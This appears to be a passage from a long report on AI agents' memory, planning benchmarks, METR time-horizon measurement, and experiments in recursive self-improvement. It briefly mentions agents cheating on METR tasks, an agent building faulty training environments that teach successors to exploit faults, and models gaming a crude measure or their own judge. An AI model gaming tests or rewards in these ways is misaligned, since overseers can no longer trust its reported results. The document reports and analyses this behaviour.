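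GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on what it could retain between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The same weights scored up to 99.9%, at a lower cost, with OpenAI's own system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With reasoning turned off, the model scored 96.7% with OpenAI's system and 35.2% with notes alone, so preserving the conversation probably helps a good deal even without hidden reasoning.

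This supports Patel's doubts about written notes, but it counts against the idea that quick learning requires new weights. With OpenAI's system, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in number of actions. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game and wrote plans in it, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", much as agents developed their own commands for Brainfuck.

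A good scaffold can also help a model that doesn't yet do well by itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games in July, before GPT-6 came out. Tycho kept one growing conversation per game and could have a program written to model the rules, then test that program against what had happened in the game. The official ranking uses different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

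The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most research. The benchmark also measures learning within a game, not what a player still knows a month later. A person who plays many such games may get better at new ones, but these scores don't show whether an agent would.

### What companies had put into use by late 2026

The memory features that leading companies have described mostly store information outside the weights. Claude keeps information from earlier chats in a separate database and consults it when needed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced an experimental setting in Codex that lets the model search its earlier messages and tool outputs for details its notes left out, such as a requirement or test result. This addresses one of Patel's complaints about Claude Code, that its summaries dropped the reasons for earlier decisions. OpenAI planned to make the setting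 the default within weeks.

Companies do let business customers update model weights. Google's Vertex AI service lets them adapt Gemini with LoRA, which works better for small adjustments than for teaching large new skills. The start-up Trajectory sells something closer to continual learning. Inc. Russia reports that its customers connect an open model to their own software, collect data on how well it performs, and use the platform to retrain it repeatedly. Two customers, Harvey and Rogo, train models in the finer points of analysing contracts and valuing companies.

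Repeated retraining puts lessons into the weights, but each model still does not change between training runs. Retraining also works best where a business can collect many examples of similar work and tell good results from bad. A law firm reviewing thousands of contracts can do that more easily than a researcher whose projects are all different. Trajectory's founders acknowledge that the process resembles recursive self-improvement, but they insist on keeping people in control of the training because they consider unsupervised self-improvement dangerous.

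## Planning and finishing long pieces of work

Good notes let an agent resume a project, but it still has to choose the next step and notice when the work has gone wrong. People call this planning, but they also use the word for the much narrower task of finding a sequence of moves that solves a puzzle with fixed rules. Language models used to fail at such puzzles, and the best ones now rival software written to solve them. It is harder to measure whether models can keep a long project on course. Recent estimates of the length of task that a leading model finishes 80% of the time range from nine minutes to about nine hours.

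### Stacking blocks

Much of the early evidence that language models can't plan came from Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues at Arizona State University. Their test suite, PlanBench, includes an old AI puzzle called Blocksworld. A robot hand holds one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose C sits on A, B is next to them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

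1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

Putting A on B as soon as C is out of the way is a mistake. The move is tempting because it achieves half of the goal, but the hand then has to take A off again before it can pick up B.

In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of these puzzles. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the familiar words. Picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". The new names make no difference to a conventional planning program, but the language models of the time solved fewer than 5% of the renamed puzzles. This is good evidence that the models relied more on familiar text about blocks than on the rules.

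GPT-4 did much better when a program checked each plan and reported the errors, solving 82% of the ordinary puzzles within 15 rounds. Kambhampati proposed using language models this way, to suggest plans that other software verifies. Coding agents now do something similar whenever they run a test.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, improved on earlier results in September 2024, solving 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones without outside checking. It still struggled with long plans, solving only about 24% of ordinary puzzles that needed at least 20 steps.

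In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared three later models with LAMA, an established planning program, on puzzles from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Renaming still lowered the models' scores, but less than it had for earlier models. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which GPT-6 Astra has mastered, are harder in one respect because a player has to discover the rules before planning.

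Language models can now solve planning puzzles, but a puzzle has a fixed goal, and the solver can usually see the whole position. In the hypothetical project on addition, the team didn't know at the start that digit positions would matter, and they had no rule for deciding whether to continue.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The most widely used measure of longer work comes from METR, the group whose report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

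1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that software can mark.
2. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give four hours, not five. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
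3. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

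Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Halving the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that β averaged about 0.6 in METR's original study, so each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the curve gives these chances:

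| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 88% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Starting from even odds at ten hours, the task length must be halved about 2.3 times to reach those odds, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about three minutes, but that is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

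The drop was larger still for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Part of this drop may come from the method. METR (2026) cautions that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because one curve with two adjustable numbers has to fit all the tasks. If a model starts solving more of the longest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model got no worse at any task.

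Factors other than length also make tasks hard. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because 0.5^0.32 is roughly 0.8. The actual drop is larger, which suggests that models fail some fairly short tasks for other reasons. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. A user who knows which tasks a model is good at can therefore do much better than the average suggests.

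### Twenty-seven hours

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) had assumed a doubling time of six or seven months. Horizons grow three- to fourfold a year at that rate, and tenfold at the newer one. If the newer rate continues, models will reach tasks that take a person a working month (160 hours) by about the end of August 2027. Lee's slower rate put this in 2028.

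METR needed new tasks because models could solve nearly all of the old ones. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest soon afterwards. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection.

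Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. Newsroom America reports that the November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones. The 27-hour figure therefore has better support than the earlier tasks could have given it. But it covers only work that software can mark, and the models did much worse on METR's tasks that required judgement.

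### What happened to real requests

OpenAI's data come from work its researchers actually wanted done. The increases in success mentioned earlier, from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, come from the report OpenAI published in November 2026. They are averages, and success depended heavily on the type of work. The figures below combine OpenAI's numbers with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks.

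| Type of work | Estimated success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Communication | 69 |
| Analysis | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29 |
| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25 |

The 29% for training environments matters most for self-improvement, because reinforcement learning depends on these environments. An agent that builds a faulty environment may train its successor to exploit the fault. Monitoring a run someone else designed is much easier, and a mistake there usually does less harm.

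According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. Nobody timed people doing the tasks. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the results in either direction, because researchers may say nothing when they give up on a bad result or when they use a good one.

The September data also counted tasks as successful when people had helped. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. TechRadar describes the November figures as tasks completed without intervention, which is a stricter standard, so joining the two series would be misleading.

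METR's formula gives a rough way to turn the November percentages into horizons. Treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw the curve through the two success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are fragile because they extrapolate from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of a few minutes. Even so, they show how optimists and sceptics can both find support in the same data. Agents got much better at long tasks, with the 50% horizon doubling about every five months, but the length of task they finish reliably may have hardly changed.

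### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam put the 80% horizon at around 9 minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Google DeepMind had published a chart like OpenAI's, but covering only one period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

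Naam then compared both figures with what forecasters would expect from a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on that index. Extending this relationship gave estimates of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their respective figures. The original "AI 2027" scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

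These ratios overstate the conflict with METR's actual measurements because they rely on an extrapolation. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours if its curve had the average slope, or two and a half hours if the curve were as flat as Opus 4.5's. These 80% horizons are roughly nine to twenty times OpenAI's 16 minutes, which is still a large gap, but ordinary differences in method could explain much of it.

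Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. Even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so if real-world horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be a little over two years behind the benchmark. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and a forecast that treats benchmark hours as hours of real research will be increasingly wrong.

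### Why the figures differ

The same task can have very different lengths in the two kinds of data. Suppose a training program crashes because of an odd setting in an in-house library. The engineer who wrote the library might fix it in 15 minutes, while a capable contractor might first need two and a half hours to understand the code. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer and acknowledges that they probably overstate how long an expert would take. Naam reports estimates of this difference as high as tenfold. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for an experienced employee, this difference could by itself explain most of a ninefold gap, but not a 33-fold gap.

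Errors in the estimated times matter too, because they flatten the curve. If the classifier rates some ten-minute tasks as two hours and some two-hour tasks as ten minutes, each group mixes easy and hard tasks, and success seems to depend less on length than it does. The 80% horizon then falls even if the 50% horizon stays the same.

Vague requests have a large effect on the 80% horizon. METR designs its tasks to be well specified, but a busy researcher may ask an agent to "clean up the evaluation code" without explaining what is wrong with it. If one request in ten were impossible to satisfy, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the model in the earlier example, this would cut the 80% horizon from two hours to 54 minutes, but the 50% horizon only from ten hours to about 7.7. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could have an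 80% horizon.

Faulty tools have much the same effect. An agent fails if the computer cluster rejects its job, even if its plan was good. Naam's adjustment is reasonable for judging the model alone, but the unadjusted figure is more relevant for judging how much research gets done, because a company has to work with the tools and instructions it has. Problems with tools and instructions are easier to fix than a model's lack of ability.

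METR's automatic marking gives AI agents' work higher scores than a demanding colleague would. A program can pass every test and still be badly organised, lack documentation or break something the tests don't cover. METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm. TechRadar reports a similar complaint from OpenAI's researchers, that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

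None of this easily explains slower growth, however. If experts always work five times faster than contractors, and one request in ten is always impossible, real-world horizons should be shorter but still double at the same rate. A change in the requests could explain the slowdown, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The data understate progress if researchers now give agents more awkward two-hour jobs, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid jobs that agents do badly. Having agents repeat a fixed sample of old requests each month would remove this problem.

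### Disputes about the human times

METR rejects several popular readings of its chart. Agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a day, because the tasks require little knowledge of a particular workplace and no cooperation with other people. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or more.

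Witkin makes a more fundamental criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He calculates that METR's original results rested on about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through its employees' professional networks. About a third of the tasks in the largest of the three collections had public solutions that models might have memorised. On the messier half of the tasks, which most resemble real work, no model tested at the time had a success rate above 30%.

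Witkin also objects that METR paid these people by the hour, which rewards slow work. The bonuses he describes partly offset that incentive. For example, on a task that took four hours on average and paid $80 an hour, working an extra hour earned $80, but the fastest person received a $320 bonus. It isn't obvious which incentive was stronger.

Such errors affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, the true horizon would be 13.5 hours instead of 27, but it would still double every 3.6 months. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. This is possible because long tasks have fewer human attempts and METR sometimes has to estimate the human times. Memorised solutions are a more serious problem for the trend, since newer models may have seen more of them. METR's use of new tasks in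 November should reduce this risk.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* raises the opposite objection, that METR holds models to a standard people may not meet. Nobody has shown that skilled people succeed half the time on very long tasks of increasing difficulty, and METR averages only the successful human attempts. If half the people who try a 30-hour task give up, an agent that succeeds half the time has done as well as they have, yet the chart places the task at the edge of the agent's ability. This is a good argument against expecting perfection from models. However, people who fail at work can often ask a colleague for help or renegotiate the task, and METR's human testers could not.

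### What half the time is worth

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, calls a 50% success rate "a low bar". He adds that a software engineer's projects may last months or years, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99% success. METR's longest estimate was about 16 hours when he wrote this, but the longer horizons since then don't resolve his concern about reliability.

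An agent that succeeds only 50% of the time can still be a very useful assistant if its work is quick to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent an eight-hour task, checks the result in one hour, and redoes the task if the agent failed. At a 50% success rate, the researcher spends five hours on average and saves three. If checking takes four hours, the average is eight and the agent saves nothing. In general, delegating saves time when checking takes less than the success rate multiplied by the length of the task.

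Agents need to be much more reliable when nobody checks their work. An agent with a 50% success rate on each task would complete a project of five such tasks, all of which must succeed, only 3% of the time. With an 80% success rate, it would complete the project 33% of the time. An agent that can detect its own failures and try again would do better, so recognising bad work may matter as much as the length of task it can handle.

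Another test for long projects is whether more time and money keep producing results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, though it considers this estimate very uncertain. METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 per run to improve a highly optimised version.

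The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. With $3,300, the best agent roughly matched a person, but with more money the person would have got further. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original.

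Improvements are unusually hard to find in the contest because people had already made most of the easy ones, and newer models may do better. But the contest tests whether a model can abandon an idea early enough to have time for the next one, which a 50% time horizon doesn't measure. That is much of the skill in a long project, since the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

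## Experiments in which a system improves itself

Many experiments now let an AI system change itself, but not every such change is recursive. Suppose a coding agent fails a task because it edited the wrong line of a file. It could respond in three ways:

- It corrects the mistake. This gives a better answer, but nothing carries over to the next task.
- It adds a tool to its scaffold that displays line numbers. This is a lasting change, because later tasks benefit too.
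- It adds a tool that also helps it edit its own scaffold, so its next improvement takes less work. Only this change is recursive.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the recursive condition measurable. Across a whole series of systems, each one must help build a successor that needs less effort to make the next improvement of similar size, or that makes a bigger improvement with the same resources. SEAL took a small step of this kind by learning to write more useful training material for itself.

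In a September 2026 survey of the field, Wu and colleagues set out criteria for judging whether a system performs tasks better, keeps its existing abilities, and improves its procedure for making updates. A rising benchmark score is evidence only of better task performance.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system works like this:

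1. It starts an archive with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
3. The parent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
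4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. Every agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, comparable to the score of the best open-source agent that people had designed. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, to replace specific pieces of text, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one.

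The archive seems to have mattered. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the changes helped with a different model and on a different benchmark. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. Evolving on Polyglot helped less on SWE-bench, raising the score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

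Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. The system also couldn't alter its tests, its archive or its rule for choosing parents. The researchers had deliberately made the first agent very simple, so some of the gain came from fixing a poor scaffold that had limited the model. Once the scaffold no longer limits the model, further progress of this kind should become harder.

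The full system outperformed two control versions, each with one part changed. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress tapered off early. In the other, the system built only on its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder.

### Whether later versions are better improvers

The system did better when its modifier could evolve than when the modifier was fixed, but this isn't enough to show recursion. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) explains that the two runs soon contain different agents, and some agents are easier to improve than others. Suppose every modifier raises agent A's score by 0.1 and agent B's by 0.8. If an early modifier works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks much better even though they are equally good.

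A swap test avoids this problem. Researchers give an early and a late modifier the same agent to improve, with the same budget, and then compare the resulting agents. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that an agent better at programming tasks will also be better at reprogramming itself. That is plausible, since editing a scaffold is programming, but deciding which feature to add may take judgement that fixing bugs doesn't. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that partly addresses this by guiding its search with a measure of how well an agent's descendants perform.

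The company Weco AI ran a swap test on its own system, AIDE², which rewrites the code of a research agent and grades each version on AI research tasks. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, AIDE² made 99 proposals in eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. But that human-built agent wrote all the proposals, so the main run improved the agent under development but did not change the agent that was proposing the improvements.

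Seven accepted proposals are weaker evidence than they seem. AIDE² keeps a proposal if its grade is the highest so far. If every version were equally good and grades differed only by luck, the first proposal would beat the original half the time, the second would be the best of three a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two further runs accepted two and four proposals, about as many as chance could produce. The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used to choose the proposals. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. But the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of them, so the later changes didn't help everywhere.

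For the swap test, Weco had the step-47 agent and the human-built agent each try to improve the step-47 agent in three runs of 50 steps. Their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The step-47 agent approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. Weco considers three runs each too few to draw a conclusion, so it remains unclear whether AIDE² had produced a better improver.

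### Four rounds of training a 30-billion-weight model

These systems edited only scaffolds. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, had agents at Amazon change a model's weights. The model was a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron with 30 billion weights, and the goal was a high score in a public contest to solve logic puzzles. Each round proceeded as follows:

1. Eight coding agents received copies of the same training set-up, which people had checked. One served as a baseline for measuring random variation, and the others explored different changes, for example to the training data.
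2. The agents launched training runs, fixed errors and evaluated the resulting models.
3. Another agent collected the results in a report.
4. A coordinating agent used the report to rewrite the search policy for the next round, including a list of dead ends.

Nobody intervened between the original set-up and the final submission. The table shows the system's scores on its internal test and on the contest's public leaderboard.

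| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The human entrants could also adjust their models to the public leaderboard, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the scores probably overstate how well every entrant would do on new puzzles.

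In the third round, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mainly by training on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The coordinator then asked for changes that would help on the leaderboard even if they lowered the internal score. Shi and colleagues describe this as the system's discovery that its own measure had become misleading, but the coordinator's permanent instructions already told it to trust the leaderboard and to use any gap between the two scores as a signal.

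The system improved a model and may have improved its own search method, since each new policy drew on earlier results. But it never used the newly trained model to direct the research, and every round restarted from the original set-up. In an earlier design, specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work, as a human team might. This design failed, and Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to unnoticed variation that accumulated from step to step. The failure raises a difficulty for recursive self-improvement, which depends on building on earlier results.

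The leaderboard score rose by 0.02 in each of the first two rounds and by 0.01 in each of the last two. The smaller gains could be the start of a plateau, but the scores are rounded and come from only one campaign. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

### A model that takes over its own development

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which a system improves itself and each accepted version runs the next round of research. The system started as Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, with a minimal scaffold. It could edit its scaffold, train its weights or do both. A separate controller checked only that each new version worked, and measured its abilities independently. Each run could last up to 30 hours.

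In one run, Qu and colleagues asked the system to improve its use of knowledge, without naming a benchmark. It first changed its scaffold, which raised its accuracy on short factual questions from 82.0% to 85.0%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained its weights on them, which raised accuracy to 88.0%. This is a short but real example of an updated system improving itself further. The run also changed other abilities.

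| Test | Original system (%) | After the knowledge run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Advanced science questions | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Command-line tasks | 12.4 | 5.6 |

By the survey's criteria, this run improved performance on the intended task but failed to keep other abilities, even though the system had instructions to preserve them. Two successive gains of equal size also don't show that the second was easier to achieve. When Qu and colleagues named the factual benchmark and let the system request its scores, accuracy fell to 65.6%, so more feedback didn't reliably help.

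Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the same starting system. Neither easily beat the smaller model. Given the same knowledge goal, Sol brought factual accuracy to 86.6% and Astra left it at 82.0%. Across the runs without benchmark feedback, Sol used little more than an hour and Astra four to seven hours, while the smaller model used at least 24. Neither of the stronger models' final systems had retrained weights. Their results may therefore reflect a tendency to stop early more than a lack of skill, but stopping early would also be a problem for a company that relied on them to build successors.

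### Where the gains level off

Improvement can plateau when only the scaffold changes. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that plan trips lasting several days. After each round, another model, Kimi K3, read a report on the runs and proposed two edits to the scaffold (the "harness" of the title), so the small models didn't improve themselves in the strict sense.

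Over 13 rounds, a model with 4 billion weights raised its score on the development tasks from 0.16 to 0.29. It did about as well on 72 tasks that had played no part in choosing the edits. A plan that the model never delivers scores zero, so

average score = share of plans delivered × average quality of delivered plans

The score, which is the share of plans delivered multiplied by their quality, rose from 0.59 × 0.266 ≈ 0.16 at the start to 0.88 × 0.332 ≈ 0.29 at the end. The scaffold had mostly stopped the model from repeating actions or running out of steps. Even if the model had delivered every plan at the final quality, the score would have reached only 0.33. Further progress required better plans, and the edits had done little to improve them. As the model finished more plans, the share of attempts that failed only because the plan was poor rose from 10% to 28%.

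Part of the difficulty was the report given to Kimi K3, which emphasised the scaffold's own checks and didn't summarise why finished plans lost marks. A better report might have allowed somewhat more improvement.

Tian and colleagues then trained the model on 82 of its own successful attempts. On the unseen tasks, this raised its score from 0.16 to 0.29 with the original scaffold, and from 0.30 to 0.38 with the improved one. For a model with 9 billion weights, training alone did about as well as training combined with the improved scaffold, so combining the two methods isn't always better than using one.

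This partly supports Lambert's view that self-improvement weakens. One kind of change reached a limit, but another produced further gains. The researchers switched methods in this experiment, and a system that could recognise the limit and make the switch itself would be much closer to sustained self-improvement.

### How much evidence the field has

Experiments of this kind have become common only very recently. Chen and colleagues searched for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in their titles or abstracts. Of the 173 they found, 106 had appeared since the start of September 2026. Ninety of the papers described an experiment and called the system in it recursively self-improving. Sixty per cent of these tested the result on tasks that were not used to select it, and only 22% evaluated at least two full repetitions of the process.

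There is even less evidence about better improvers. Chen and colleagues identified 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four had run a swap test with identical starting points and matched budgets. An AI assistant did the audit's first round of classification and made many mistakes. In a random sample that a person also classified, the corrected shares were 45% for separate test tasks and 14% for repetitions, so the larger percentages are probably too high.

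In their survey, Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies don't establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. They identify the main constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and independent testing.

### Models that learn from their own output

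A theoretical objection holds that some forms of self-improvement must fail however good the engineering is. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, considers a model that trains repeatedly on a mixture of outside information and its own output. If P is the true distribution of the data, Q the model's current distribution and α the share of outside information, the next model trains on

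αP + (1 − α)Q

Zenil argues that if α shrinks towards zero, the model will lose variety, because any finite sample of its output misses some rare possibilities. It will also drift away from the truth, because random errors accumulate and nothing corrects them.

A bell curve shows both effects. Start with a curve of variance σ², draw 100 random samples from it, and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those samples most probable. Then draw 100 samples from the new curve and repeat. The fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round:

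expected variance after t rounds = σ² × (1 − 1/100)^t

After 100 rounds, the curve's average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and in a typical run only about 13% of the original variance remains. The centre of the curve moves at random, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the 100 rounds.

In language, rare expressions disappear first. An expression that occurs in one sentence out of a thousand has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 sentences, and if it is absent, a model that copied the sample exactly would never use it again. Larger samples slow the decline greatly. With 10,000 samples per round, the bell curve's expected variance falls by only about 1% in 100 rounds.

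### What outside checks change

The usual reply is that self-improving systems can also learn from outside information, which software tests, proof checkers and experiments supply. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and a proof checker discards the rest, every remaining solution is correct, even though the model wrote them all. Training on these solutions can make the model better.

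Zenil accepts much of this. His definition of outside information includes feedback from an environment, results from a simulator and outputs that an external checker has confirmed. He also shows that in an idealised case the model converges on the truth if α stays above a fixed minimum. In the bell-curve example, drawing ten of the 100 samples from the original curve each round keeps the expected variance at about 95% of its starting value indefinitely.

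The theorem therefore doesn't apply to most of the experiments above. The Darwin Gödel Machine never trained its model and used programming tests to judge its agents. Shi and colleagues' system trained a model but had an external leaderboard.

Zenil's case against runaway self-improvement also depends on the assumption that a system would rely less and less on outside information as it became more autonomous. Greater autonomy doesn't imply this, because a laboratory without human staff could still run experiments and compile code, and the results wouldn't depend on what its models predicted. The laboratory would need less human input but could have more outside information than before.

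The objection is stronger where there is no independent check. Zenil points out that a learned judge can deteriorate along with the model it judges, and that a model will learn to exploit a crude fixed measure. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy, measured separately, stayed the same. Research judgement is especially vulnerable because there is no quick test for it. A company that let a model grade its own research proposals, then trained the next model on those graded highest, would come close to the closed loop in Zenil's theorem.

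## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Most experiments with self-improving agents change one scaffold or one small model. The leading AI companies use AI throughout the development of much larger models, so any speed-up in research as a whole should appear there first. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. Its models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, probably mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up at about the same time. It isn't yet clear from the data whether Anthropic's gain is a one-time increase or the start of continuing acceleration.

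### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

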